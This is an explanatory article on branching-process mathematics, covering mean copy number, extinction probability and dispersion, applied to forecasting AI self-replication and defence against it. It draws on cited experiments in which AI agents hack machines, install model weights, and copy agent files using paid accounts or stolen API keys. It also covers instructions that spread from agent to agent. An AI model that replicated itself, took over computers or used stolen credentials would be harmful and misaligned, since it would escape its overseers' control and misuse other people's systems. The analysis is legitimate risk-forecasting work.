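# Mean copy number and extinction probability in forecasts of AI self-replication

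## What is being counted when an AI system copies itself?

In the study of AI risk, self-replication is a process in which a running AI system obtains computing resources, sets up another running system on them, and leaves the new system able to repeat the process. An inactive duplicate is only a file. When the duplicates can install further duplicates, the process can continue without anyone's help, and stopping it requires finding every copy. AI systems have already copied themselves from machine to machine in laboratory tests. To predict what such systems would do outside the laboratory, forecasters often rely on one number, the average number of new copies that each copy makes. They predict growth if it is above one and decline if it is below one.

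That average is hard to interpret without a definition of a copy, and researchers use different ones. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) defines self-replication much as above: the agent acquires new computing power and deploys copies, which then repeat the process. However, its success rates count a run as successful once the newly installed model answers a request. Whether that model can copy itself to a further machine is a separate, stricter test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes the stricter condition in RepliBench, its set of tests of the component skills, where one group of tasks checks whether a deployed copy can do the same task again. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) requires the model, its application code and the software environment it runs in to all arrive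 on the other machine. Success rates that require only an answered request will tend to overstate how many copies can reproduce, and nobody can tell by how much from the rate alone.

### Weights, agent files and instructions

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it acquired in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe small models that might spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes, carrying their weights along or downloading them again from a public site. The count should be of running systems, because a weight file on a disk does not reproduce. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts active systems that can help add more. Copying weights or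 seizing a computer therefore does not raise the count by itself, and a controller and its internal helper agents count as one system. The count also includes existing AI systems that the population recruits, which a definition based on copying leaves out.

Which model ends up running also matters. The Claude and GPT models that Air and colleagues tested have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model that anyone can download. Each success produced a running copy of Qwen. This fairly tests skill at breaking in and installing a model, but the Claude lineage still has only its original member.

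Copying an agent takes much less data when the model stays where it is. An agent built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running autonomous agents, gets its identity from a few text files that hold its instructions and memory, around 50 kilobytes in all. It can do its reasoning with a company-hosted model that it reaches over the internet. To copy itself, the agent puts its files on another server, starts the program there, and supplies access to a hosted model through a paid account or a stolen key. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each fills a terabyte, about twenty million times the size of the agent's files. Having so little to copy should raise the number of copies each agent can make, though every copy still depends on the company that hosts the model. A thousand agents may all use one set of weights in one datacentre, so a forecast that counts agents would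 record a thousand copies even if no weights had escaped.

When instructions spread from agent to agent, no new system starts. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that pass between agents already running. An agent that adopts an idea writes it into its own files and urges it on the agents it meets. Researchers must choose what to count as a case of this kind of spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts each pairing of an agent with one active session, and the weights stay fixed throughout. *EVOMAL* (2026), which concerns coding agents that write and store reusable skills, counts infected skills in the library. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) counts personal assistants that have taken up a planted goal from a shared document. An agent with three affected sessions is three cases if the unit is the session, but one if the unit is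 the assistant.

The number of agents already running also limits how far instructions can spread, and an affected session can return to normal. It is also harder to tell when a lineage of instructions has ended. In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulations, a line of infection that seemed dead could resume because the contaminated documents were still in circulation. Some of the messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues followed kept passing from agent to agent as readily as before, even after the original ideology had dissolved. Whether those lineages survived depends on what the observer counts as spreading. The same arithmetic can be used for weights, agent files and instructions, but a forecaster who applies a rate measured on one of them to another is mixing units.

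### Offspring counts and R

In that arithmetic, a *copy* is one running AI system that can itself try to set up more of the same kind. An *introduction* is one event that starts a lineage, such as a single uncontrolled release, and a *lineage* is the founding copy together with all its descendants. The founder is generation zero, the systems it sets up are generation one, and so on. Converting generations into days requires the *generation interval*, which is how long after its own start a copy typically produces its offspring. A copy's *offspring count* is the number of new working copies it makes before it stops or someone shuts it down, and *R* is the mean offspring count.

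Reports of experiments more often give a success rate than an offspring count, but systems with the same success rate can produce very different numbers of offspring. Zhang and colleagues recorded both measures. In one of their settings, an agent had to keep an overloaded service running and could start replicas of itself to share the work. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B each replicated in all ten of their trials, a success rate of 100%. Claude made 20 replicas in total and Qwen made 66, so the means were 2.0 and 6.6 per trial. Neither mean is an estimate of R in the wild, because the counts cover a single generation and come from a task that called for some replication.

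Calculating R from a success rate requires knowing how many tries each copy gets. In the simplest form of the rule, given by Papadopoulos and colleagues, an idea that is passed on with probability *p* at each encounter spreads exponentially only if each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. If *p* is one in five, each agent must meet more than five others.

Crawley and Tanaka add losses. In each interval of time a system's attempt succeeds with some probability, a success adds some average number of new systems, and the environment removes some fraction of the existing ones. The population grows when additions per system exceed losses per system. Their growth equation does not contain R, but R follows from it. If a fraction *m* of systems disappears in each interval, the average system lasts 1/*m* intervals, so

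R = (chance of success per interval × new systems per success) ÷ *m*.

Suppose the chance of success is 10% per interval, each success adds two systems, and defenders remove 5% of systems per interval. The average system then lasts 20 intervals and R is 4. If the defenders remove 25% instead, it lasts four intervals and R is 0.8. R changes even though the software is the same, because it also depends on the system's surroundings, so a laboratory cannot measure it by testing the system alone.

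### Mean, variance and the Poisson distribution

Suppose that ten copies have stopped running. Three made no new copies, four made one each, one made two, and two made three each. Together they made twelve, a mean of 1.2 per copy. The variance measures how much the individual counts differ from the mean. It is the average of their squared differences from 1.2, which here is 1.16. It would be zero if every copy had made the same number.

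Counts like these arise naturally when a copy makes many attempts, each with a small chance of success and none affecting the others. A copy that tries 60 machines with a 2% chance at each will average 1.2 successes. As the attempts grow more numerous and the chance at each one shrinks, with the mean held fixed, the counts approach a pattern that mathematicians call the Poisson distribution. Its formula gives the probability of exactly *k* offspring as

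P(*k*) = e^(−R) × R^*k* ÷ *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (with 0! equal to 1). For R = 1.2 it gives a 30% chance of no offspring, 36% of one, 22% of two, 9% of three and 3% of four or more, close to the ten copies above.

A Poisson distribution has a single parameter, its mean, which also equals its variance. If a forecaster assumes that the number of offspring per copy follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, then R determines the whole distribution, including the probability that a copy leaves no offspring. Without this or another assumption about the distribution's form, R specifies only the mean.

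### The basic model and its appeal

The simplest model of a lineage is the Galton–Watson branching process, named after two Victorians who used it to study the disappearance of surnames. It begins with one copy, which produces a random number of offspring drawn from a fixed distribution. Every later copy's number of offspring is a new draw from the same distribution, and the lineage ends if a generation has no copies.

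The model assumes that copies act independently, so one copy's failure is no evidence about another's chances. It also assumes that the offspring distribution is the same for every copy in every generation, and that hardware does not run out, so the thousandth copy finds a new machine as easily as the first. Some work on AI systems states these assumptions explicitly. *EVOMAL* treats its spreading skills as a homogeneous Galton–Watson process, with the same parameters for every infected individual in every round, and sets aside the filling-up of the library as a deviation from the model. Crawley and Tanaka's baseline case also assumes independent attempts, a constant rate of loss and no scarcity of computing power. Any of the three assumptions can fail, for instance when one security patch shuts out every copy on the same day.

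The expected size of each generation follows in one step. If a generation has 50 copies and each leaves 1.2 on average, the next will have 60 on average. Every generation multiplies the expected number by R, so a lineage that starts from one copy has an expected R^*n* copies in generation *n*. (This result does not even need independence. It is enough that each copy leaves R on average whatever has happened before.)

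| R | Expected copies in generation 5 | In generation 10 | In generation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 |
| 2.0 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Forecasters like the mean copy number, R, because they can estimate it from a success rate and a guess at the number of tries, and it lets them project the expected population over time. That population doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln R generations, which is 3.8 generations at R = 1.2 and one generation at R = 2. Zhou and Freeman make this type of statement when they write that a replicator on household devices might be slow, "with a doubling time of days".

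Palisade Research, the group behind the experiments of Air and colleagues, built a public simulator that chains together its measured success rates and copying times. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, which is the no-scarcity assumption in its strongest form. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Claude Opus reached 13,000 replicas in twelve hours in this simulation. If it began with a single copy, that is a doubling about every 53 minutes. In the underlying tests, however, Opus installed Qwen, so chaining Opus's success rate assumes that every replica is as skilled as Opus.

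The table also shows why one is the threshold for R. Expected numbers grow without limit when R is above one and shrink towards zero when it is below, and a small change in R can move a lineage across that threshold. *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives the usual reading, that an outbreak grows while R is above one and dies out when R is below one. *AgentWorm* (2026) multiplies an assumed five contacts per cycle by measured success rates of 0.40 to 0.84, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle. It labels this figure R₀, the epidemiologists' symbol for R at the start of an outbreak, and makes the stronger claim that any value above one "guarantees a self-sustaining exponential outbreak".

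"Guarantees" is a strong word for an average. R^*n* is the mean over all the histories a lineage might have, but a real release has only one, and the mean doesn't show how those histories differ. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of leaving no offspring and a 10% chance of leaving twelve. R is then 1.2 and the expected number of copies in generation 20 is 38, both the same as in the Poisson example, but nine in ten introductions would end with the founder.

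## How can copies that average more than one successor still die out?

Victorian writers on population noticed the same puzzle in surnames. Prominent families kept disappearing while the population grew, and some writers inferred that comfort and intelligence make people less fertile. The statistician Francis Galton thought the inference was hasty. The botanist Alphonse de Candolle had pointed out that chance alone ends many family lines, because some men have no sons. To tell whether prominent families were dying out unusually often, researchers needed to know how many lines chance would end anyway. Galton tried to calculate this by hand for 10,000 people, gave up when the arithmetic became too tedious, and in 1873 posed the problem to readers of the *Educational Times*.

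In *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families* (1874), the mathematician Henry William Watson and Galton worked through an example in which men have up to five sons, and 1.25 on average. Of every thousand surnames, 237 disappear in the first generation, 109 more in the second and only 6 in the tenth, by which time 533 have gone. Watson concluded that all surnames eventually disappear, even while the male population grows without limit. He argued that "a surname once lost can never be recovered" and that every generation brings a new chance of loss. Both premises are true, but the chance of loss can shrink so fast from one generation to the next that the chances add up to less than one. Under Watson's own rule, total losses level off at about 553 per thousand.

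Bienaymé, a French inspector of finances, had given the right answer 29 years earlier. In *De la loi de multiplication et de la durée des familles* (1845), he wrote that family lines die out if men average fewer than one son, and also, more slowly, if they average exactly one. If they average more than one, the chance of extinction approaches a limit below 100%. In his example of an average of exactly one, every man has an equal chance of two sons or none, and about five lines in a hundred would remain after 11 or 12 centuries. The note gave no proof and appeared in what Seneta, in *Bienaymé, Irenée-Jules*, calls a now-obscure newspaper-journal. The economist A. A. Cournot printed a proof in 1847, but Watson's error still went uncorrected for more than fifty years, according to Jagers's *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective* (2009). The geneticist J. B. S.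 Haldane got the answer basically right, and J. F. Steffensen published a fully correct statement in 1930.

Bienaymé's limit is the *extinction probability*, *q*, the chance that a lineage started by one copy eventually has no running copies left. The chance of *take-off*, meaning that the lineage escapes early extinction and reaches sustained growth, is 1 − *q*.

### The equation for q

Calculating *q* requires the whole offspring distribution. Write p₀ for the chance that a copy makes no new copies, p₁ for the chance that it makes one, and so on. Mathematicians pack these numbers into a single function, the *generating function*:

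f(*s*) = p₀ + p₁*s* + p₂*s*² + p₃*s*³ + …

Here *s* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that each new copy independently has a chance *s* of crashing on its first day. Then f(*s*) is the chance that all of one copy's offspring do so. The first term is the chance that a copy has no offspring, in which case there are none that could avoid crashing. The third term is the chance p₂ that a copy has two offspring, multiplied by the chance *s*² that both crash. For the ten stopped copies described earlier, the function is 0.3 + 0.4*s* + 0.1*s*² + 0.2*s*³.

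Now replace the crash with a slower fate, the extinction of a copy's whole line of descendants. The founder's lineage dies out exactly when the lines of all its offspring die out. Each of those offspring is in the same position as the founder was, so its line dies out with the same probability *q*, and the basic model assumes that the lines are independent. Therefore

*q* = f(*q*).

For the ten copies this equation has two solutions from 0 to 1, which are 0.686 and 1, and the extinction probability *q* is the smaller one. If *q*ₙ is the chance that the lineage has ended by generation *n*, then *q*₀ = 0, because the founder is running at the start. By the same reasoning as before, the chance that the lineage has ended by the next generation is f(*q*ₙ), so the values rise through 0, 0.3, 0.434, 0.509 and so on. They can never pass a solution *r* of the equation, because f never decreases, so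 if *q*ₙ is no larger than *r*, then f(*q*ₙ) is no larger than f(*r*), which equals *r*. The sequence starts below every solution and settles on a value that is itself a solution, so that value must be the smallest one. Lineages founded by these copies would therefore die out more than two times in three, even though the copies average 1.2 successors each.

The number 1 always solves the equation, because the probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on add up to one. Watson found only that solution. According to Athreya and Ney (2011), in *T. E. Harris and Branching Processes*, the mathematician T. E. Harris recognized that Watson and Galton had the right equation but failed to notice that the relevant root is less than 1 when the mean is above one.

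### Why the threshold is at one

Whether a smaller solution exists depends on R. On a graph from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1, the solutions are the points where the curve f(*s*) meets the diagonal line *y* = *s*. The two always meet at *s* = 1, where the curve's slope is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …, the mean offspring count R. To the left of that point, the curve gets flatter or stays straight, because none of its terms has a negative coefficient.

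If R is above one, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at the right-hand end, so it lies below the diagonal just to the left. At *s* = 0 its height is p₀, which is zero or more, so it must meet the diagonal again somewhere to the left of *s* = 1, and *q* is below one. If R is one or less, the curve is no steeper than the diagonal anywhere, so it stays above the diagonal until the two meet at the right-hand end. The only solution is then 1, so extinction is certain. *Branching processes* (Roch, 2023) gives the full proof.

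The one exception is a lineage in which every copy makes exactly one successor. R is then one, the curve coincides with the diagonal, and the lineage continues forever with a single running copy. If the number of successors varies at all around a mean of one, the lineage is certain to die out.

If copies have some chance of leaving no offspring, a lineage cannot survive indefinitely by staying at a modest size. Suppose it kept returning to ten copies. Each time, there would be the same chance that all ten leave no offspring, and over unlimited returns that would eventually happen. Roch proves that in the basic model every such lineage either dies out or grows without limit. A real lineage would run out of machines first, but take-off is still a meaningful event because a supercritical lineage is heading, early in its history, for either extinction or very large growth.

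### Four lineages with the same mean

The rest of the distribution determines how far *q* falls below one. The copies in each row of this table average exactly two successors, so the expected population is the same in every row.

| How copies reproduce (R = 2 in every row) | Chance that a copy makes none | Extinction probability *q* | Chance of take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy makes exactly two | 0% | 0 | 100% |
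| Poisson distribution | 14% | 0.20 | 80% |
| Steady copying, with removal at half the rate | 33% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Nine in ten make none, one in ten makes twenty | 90% | 0.92 | 8% |

In the third row, a copy reproduces at a constant rate until defenders find and remove it, which happens at half that rate. Each copy therefore has a 2/3 chance of reproducing before it is removed and a 1/3 chance of being removed first. If it reproduces, the lines of both resulting copies must end for the whole line to die out, so the extinction probability *q* satisfies *q* = 1/3 + (2/3)*q*². The smaller solution, 1/2, is the extinction probability.

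The table contradicts *AgentWorm*'s claim that any value above one guarantees an outbreak. A fifth of introductions would fail with Poisson offspring, and more than nine in ten would fail in the last row. Similarly uneven reproduction appears in human history, where Jagers notes that realistic family patterns combine a mean of 2 with an extinction probability of 0.75. Epidemiologists summarise the unevenness with a dispersion number, *k*.

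Closer to the threshold of R = 1, extinction is common even when successors are spread fairly evenly across copies. *The Branching Process* (2025), a review of uses in ecology and evolution, gives Poisson extinction probabilities of 0.824 at R = 1.1 and 0.980 at R = 1.01. When R is just above one, the Poisson probability of take-off is about 2(R − 1). If a forecaster has shown only that R is slightly above one, take-off from a single release is possible but unlikely.

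The last row of the table shows the calculation at work. Its generating function is f(*s*) = 0.9 + 0.1*s*^20. Starting from 0, the first step gives 0.9, the chance that the founder makes no copies. The second gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^20, which is 0.912. The steps quickly become small:

| Generation | Chance that the lineage has ended | Expected copies, ended lineages included | Average copies in lineages still running |
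|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9000 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.9122 | 4 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.9159 | 8 | 95 |
| 4 | 0.9173 | 16 | 193 |
| 5 | 0.9178 | 32 | 389 |
| 10 | 0.9181 | 1,024 | about 12,500 |

Of the lineages that die out, 98% end with the founder, before it makes any copies. If the founder does make twenty copies, the lineage still has an 18% chance of dying out, since each copy has only one chance in ten of reproducing. In the Poisson case with the same R, *The Branching Process* gives an average time to extinction of about 1.5 generations among lineages that die out. At R = 1.1, the average is about four generations.

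### Growth among the survivors

The expected count can be correct even though almost no actual lineage has close to that many copies, as the last two columns of the table show. Out of 1,000 introductions, about 918 would have no copies in generation 10, and the other 82 would average about 12,500. The average across all 1,000 introductions is therefore roughly 1,024 copies.

The same division works for any supercritical lineage. Lineages that have died out add nothing to the average, so the average size of the survivors is the overall average divided by the proportion that survive. Once early extinctions are over, this equals R^*n* multiplied by 1/(1 − *q*). The multiplier is 1.25 for the Poisson row of the R = 2 table, 2 for steady removal and about 12 for the most uneven case. Roch's version of the result requires the offspring count to have a finite variance, which it has in all four rows.

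Surviving lineages also differ in size. In the most uneven case, the standard deviation of their sizes in late generations is about three quarters of the average. Much of this difference arises in the first few generations, when one extra success can double the size of all later generations. *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures* represents this early luck as a random multiplier that applies to the lineage permanently.

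Estimates of R tend to be too high when they are based on lineages that grew large enough to notice. In generation 5 of the table, the average surviving lineage has 389 copies. An analyst who assumed steady growth from a single copy would estimate that each copy makes 3.3 successors, although the true mean is 2. Most of the error comes from the first generation, in which the founder of every surviving lineage made 20 successors. Growth measured from generation 1 to generation 5 gives an estimate of 2.1.

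Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, found the same effect in simulated disease outbreaks with Poisson offspring and R = 1.3. Outbreaks that took off grew faster at first than the long-run rate. They calculated that the effective transmission rate at the very start of a surviving outbreak is multiplied by 1 + *q*, where *q* is the extinction probability. At R = 1.3 that is an increase of about 58%, which fades as the outbreak grows. They warn that fitting a model without this correction to early data can overestimate the reproduction number.

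The correction also changes estimates of when an outbreak began. Czuppon and colleagues used it to date the origin of the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus to early August 2020, based on a first detected sample taken on 20 September. An investigator who found 12,500 copies of an AI system and assumed they had doubled every generation from one founder would place the release 13.6 generations back. In the most uneven case above, a surviving lineage of that size would typically be ten generations old.

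Budd and Mann (2018) give a more extreme example from palaeontology in *History is written by the victors*. They modelled a group of species that began 500 million years ago and has 10,000 living members. Species in the model split only slightly more often than they go extinct. At the underlying growth rate, such groups would average about 210 species today, counting those that died out. Only 2.1% survive that long, so the survivors average 210/0.021 = 10,000 species. The surviving group's observed growth rate at the beginning is about 100 times the underlying average. Surviving groups would show such an early burst on average even if the underlying rates never changed, so a biologist who looked only at living groups might seek a special cause where none is needed.

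An estimate of R for AI systems must include the offspring counts of all copies, even founders that made none, which are the least likely to be noticed. In the most uneven case, a failed introduction will usually have been a single process that ran for a while on one machine.

### Many introductions

A forecast for one release does not apply to many. If each release starts with one copy and their fates are independent, all *n* releases die out with probability *q*^*n*. Athreya and Ney state this for any number of founders, and *EVOMAL* uses the same expression for cascades that begin with several infected individuals.

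With the most uneven distribution, one introduction has an 8% chance of taking off. With nine introductions, at least one take-off is more likely than not. With fifty, the chance that none takes off is about 1%, and on average about four do. A developer looking only at its own single release could therefore correctly conclude that take-off is unlikely, while a government using the same model to look at every release in the country could correctly conclude that at least one take-off is likely.

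The formula also implies that a release that dies out is only weak evidence that R is below one, because lineages often disappear by chance, as de Candolle observed of surnames. Suppose an analyst considers two hypotheses equally likely: R is below one, or copies follow the most uneven pattern with R = 2. Extinction is certain under the first and 92% likely under the second, so after one release dies out, the analyst should raise the probability of the first from 50% to only 52%. After ten independent failures, it should be about 70%.

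If R stays at one or below, more introductions cannot produce take-off, because each lineage's extinction probability, *q*, is 1 except in the trivial case where every copy makes exactly one successor. Using *q*^50 as the chance that all fifty introductions fail also assumes that they fail independently. If one security patch could end every lineage at once, *q*^50 would badly understate that chance.

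### When a lineage counts as established

The same formula applies partway through a lineage's history. If *n* copies are running, each can be treated as the founder of its own line. The whole lineage dies out only if all *n* lines do, so the chance of extinction is again *q*^*n*. The number of copies needed to bring that chance below 1% is the logarithm of 0.01 divided by the logarithm of *q*, rounded up.

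For the Poisson distribution with R = 2, where *q* is 0.20, three running copies are enough. With steady removal, where *q* is 0.5, it takes seven, and in the most uneven case it takes 54. The number of copies needed to make chance extinction unlikely therefore varies eighteenfold between distributions with the same mean. The number needed rises further when R is near the threshold. In the earlier example with R = 1.2, where nine copies in ten make no successors and the tenth makes twelve, *q* is 0.966 and it takes 134 copies.

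In these thresholds, *n* is the number of copies that can still reproduce. It excludes systems that only answer requests and copies that have already made their last successor. A monitoring team that finds thirty copies therefore can't tell from that count alone whether the lineage is established. If all thirty can still reproduce, it almost certainly is under the Poisson assumption, but in the most uneven case with R = 2 the lineage would still have an 8% chance of dying out without further intervention.

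In that most uneven case, if defenders cut a lineage from 54 running copies to ten and nothing else changes, its chance of dying out by itself rises from 1% to 43%. Defenders can also raise *q* by making reproduction harder. If they bring R down to 0.8 and hold it there, even a million running copies will eventually die out, and the expected number falls below one after 62 generations.

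## What changes when a few copies make most of the successors?

Epidemiologists studied this question after the SARS epidemic of 2003, in which most patients infected nobody and a few infected ten or more. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005) used contact-tracing records for eight diseases that spread by direct contact. These records show who infected whom, so they can be used to count how many people each patient infected. For SARS in Singapore, the mean was 1.63. According to the fitted model, 73% of patients had an expected count below one, and 6% had one above eight.

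### The dispersion number *k*

The model has two layers of chance. Each patient has a personal rate, which is the number of people that patient would infect on average. These rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities, with mean R. The number of people the patient actually infects then follows a Poisson distribution around the personal rate. Together the two layers produce the *negative binomial distribution*. It has two parameters, the mean R and the dispersion *k* (a different *k* from the one in the Poisson formula, which stood for a count). Its variance is

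R + R²/*k*.

When *k* is very large, individual rates hardly differ and the distribution is almost Poisson. A small *k* means that most rates are close to zero and a few are very high. As a rule of thumb, a small *k* roughly equals the share of cases that cause 80% of new infections, according to *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*. If AI copies had a *k* of 0.1, about 10% of them would make 80% of the successors.

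Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.16 for SARS in Singapore. They concluded that extinction is more likely, and outbreaks are "rarer but more explosive", in models with this much individual variation than in models based on the average alone.

Some diseases spread even more unevenly. Kim, Mogasale and colleagues (2026), in *Transmission dynamics of Nipah virus in Bangladesh and India, 2001–2026*, counted the people infected by each of 323 patients in 67 outbreaks and estimated *k* at 0.04, with a range of 0.03 to 0.06. Forty of the outbreaks had only one patient. Nipah's R is below one, so its outbreaks end whatever the value of *k*. Andes virus is a better match for a supercritical AI lineage. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* takes an R of 2.12 from one cluster of cases, counted before control measures began, and finds a *k* of 0.316. These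 figures show how uneven reproduction can be, but *k* for AI systems has to be measured in tests on those systems.

### Extinction at a given *k*

The generating function of the negative binomial distribution is f(*s*) = (1 + R(1 − *s*)/*k*)^(−*k*). The extinction probability is therefore the smallest solution of

*q* = (1 + R(1 − *q*)/*k*)^(−*k*).

With R = 2 and *k* = 1, this becomes 2*q*² − 3*q* + 1 = 0, with solutions 1/2 and 1, so *q* is 0.5. The earlier case of steady copying and removal gives the same answer because it has the same offspring distribution. Identical copies in identical surroundings can therefore have a *k* of 1 just because some happen to run longer than others.

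| *k* (R = 2 in every row) | Variance | Chance that a copy makes none | Extinction probability *q* | Chance of take-off | Average size of surviving lineages, relative to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (Poisson) | 2 | 14% | 0.20 | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 1 | 6 | 33% | 0.50 | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 10 | 45% | 0.64 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 0.1 | 42 | 74% | 0.89 | 11% | 9.1 times |

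The last two columns show the "rarer but more explosive" pattern. At *k* = 0.1, one introduction in nine takes off, and the lineages that do are on average about nine times as large as expected from R alone. It takes six introductions for the chance of at least one take-off to reach about 50%. A lineage needs 40 copies that can still reproduce before its chance of dying out by luck falls below 1%, compared with three in the Poisson case.

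A higher R does not always make up for uneven reproduction. With the Andes virus figures, *q* is 0.71, whereas a Poisson distribution with the same mean would give 0.17. Even when R is 3.35, the top of the credible range for that cluster, and *k* is 0.257, *q* is still 0.64, so the lineage is much less likely to take off than a Poisson lineage with a mean of only 2.

The relative gap is widest when R is close to one. At R = 1.1, a Poisson lineage has a 17.6% chance of take-off, but a lineage with *k* = 0.1 has only a 1.7% chance. Forecasters' errors are also likely to matter most near R = 1 if reproduction is fairly even. *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* made small random changes to negative binomial distributions and recalculated *q* each time. When *k* was large, *q* was most sensitive near R = 1.

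### Why more spread never helps survival

A higher variance does not always mean a higher extinction probability, although *q* does rise with the variance in the table. In the earlier example, nine copies in ten make no successors and one in ten makes twenty. That lineage has a mean of 2 and a variance of 36, which is lower than the 42 in the table's last row. Its extinction probability is 0.92, which is higher than the 0.89 in that row.

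A stricter way of comparing distributions does settle the matter. A function is *convex* if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. An offspring count Y is more spread out than a count X *in the convex order* if, for every convex function, the average value of the function is at least as large for Y as for X. X and Y then have the same mean, and Y's variance is at least as large as X's. For example, if some copies that would have made two successors instead make one or three with equal chances, the new distribution is more spread out in this sense.

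The proof that extra spread never lowers *q* takes only a few lines:

1. For any *s* between 0 and 1, *s*^*x* is a convex function of *x*. The average of *s*^X is therefore no larger than the average of *s*^Y. These averages are the generating functions, so f_X(*s*) ≤ f_Y(*s*) for every such *s*.
2. Let *x*ₙ and *y*ₙ be the chances that the two lineages have ended by generation *n*. Both are 0 at the start.
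3. If *x*ₙ ≤ *y*ₙ, then f_X(*x*ₙ) ≤ f_X(*y*ₙ), because generating functions never decrease, and f_X(*y*ₙ) ≤ f_Y(*y*ₙ) by step 1. Hence *x*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *y*ₙ₊₁.
4. The order holds in every generation, so it also holds for the limits, which are the two extinction probabilities.

Each extra successor lowers the chance that a copy's line dies out by less than the one before, because it helps only if the lines of all the earlier successors die out. A twentieth successor, for example, helps only if the other nineteen lines die out. Taking one successor from a copy that has two therefore raises the chance of extinction by more than giving one to another copy that has two lowers it.

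Leskelä and Ngo (2015) prove this result in *The impact of degree variability on connectivity properties of large networks*. They also prove that if one distribution is at least as likely as another to exceed each possible count, its *q* is no higher than the other's.

By the convex order, the worst case is the "long shot" distribution described by Sawaya and Klaere (2012) in *Extinction in a branching process*, in which a copy makes either no successors or the maximum number. No other distribution with the same mean and maximum has a higher *q*, because the curve *s*^*x* never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends. With a mean of 2 and a maximum of 20, the long shot is the nine-in-ten lineage above, whose *q* of 0.918 is the highest possible. If no maximum is known, *q* could be close to 1 even when the mean is very high. For example, if each copy has a 1% chance of making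 10,000 successors and otherwise makes none, the mean is 100, but 99% of lineages end with the founder.

Knowing more about the distribution narrows the range of possible extinction probabilities. Sawaya and Klaere compared two distributions with a mean of 2 and a maximum of 20. One was binomial, as when a copy makes twenty tries with a 10% chance at each, and the other was a truncated geometric distribution, which is close to the *k* = 1 row of the table. The true extinction probabilities are 0.181 for the binomial and 0.499 for the geometric. A forecaster who knew only the mean and maximum could conclude only that *q* is at most 0.918 in both cases. Adding the variance lowers that limit to 0.333 for the binomial and 0.641 for the geometric. Adding the averages of the third and fourth powers of the count separates the two ranges, to 0.083–0.207 for the binomial and 0.404–0.534 for the geometric.

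The ordering result is also useful for defence. Suppose copies have Poisson offspring with R = 2 and defenders can bring R down to 1.5. If they make every copy a quarter less productive, *q* rises from 0.20 to 0.42. If they instead stop a quarter of copies completely and leave the others alone, *q* rises to 0.56, because the offspring counts are more spread out around the same mean. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues found that fully isolating some patients has the same advantage over slightly reducing everyone's infectiousness.

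The assumption that the mean is fixed can fail in networks. Leskelä and Ngo compared two large random networks whose nodes have two links on average. The largest connected group contained 89.2% of nodes in the more variable network and 87.0% in the other. A spreading process arrives at a node through one of its links, so it reaches well-connected nodes more often, and those nodes have more onward links to spread along. The average number of onward links was 1.375 in the more variable network and 1.125 in the other. If the computers that an AI system can reach most easily also have the most connections, uneven connections will raise R itself, and the chance of take-off could then go up.

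### A minimum chance of take-off

A forecaster who knows the mean and variance can put a lower limit on the chance of take-off, without knowing anything else about the distribution. If X is the offspring count and R is above one, then

1 − *q* ≥ 2(R − 1) ÷ E[X(X − 1)],

where E[X(X − 1)] is the average of X(X − 1), which equals the variance plus R² − R. *Component structure of the configuration model* (2016) gives a short proof. Write *t* for the chance of take-off, 1 − *q*. For any whole number *m*, (1 − *t*)^*m* is at most 1 − *mt* + *m*(*m* − 1)*t*²/2. Replacing *m* by the offspring count and averaging turns the left side into f(*q*), which equals *q*, or 1 − *t*. So

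1 − *t* ≤ 1 − R*t* + E[X(X − 1)]*t*²/2.

Subtracting 1 from both sides, dividing by *t* and rearranging gives the limit.

For R = 2, the lower limit on the chance of survival is 50% in the Poisson case, compared with a true chance of 80%. At *k* = 0.1, the limit is 4.5% and the true chance is 11%. As R approaches one, the limit becomes nearly exact for any fixed pattern with a finite variance, which gives the earlier approximation of 2(R − 1) for Poisson offspring. For the negative binomial, the approximation is 2(R − 1) divided by 1 + 1/*k*, so at *k* = 0.1 a lineage just above the threshold has about one eleventh of the Poisson chance.

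Rare but very large successor counts can make the limit almost useless. One example in *Component structure of the configuration model* allows a case where R is 1.01, about half of copies make two successors, about half make none, and one in a trillion makes a hundred million. The copies with a hundred million successors are so rare that they barely affect extinction, and the chance of take-off is about 1.96%. But they raise E[X(X − 1)] to about 10,000, so the limit falls to 0.0002%.

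Counting only two successors for each giant gives a better lower limit on the chance of take-off. R drops to 1.0099, E[X(X − 1)] drops to about the same number, and the limit becomes 1.96%. This limit also holds for the real lineage, because removing successors can only reduce the chance of take-off.

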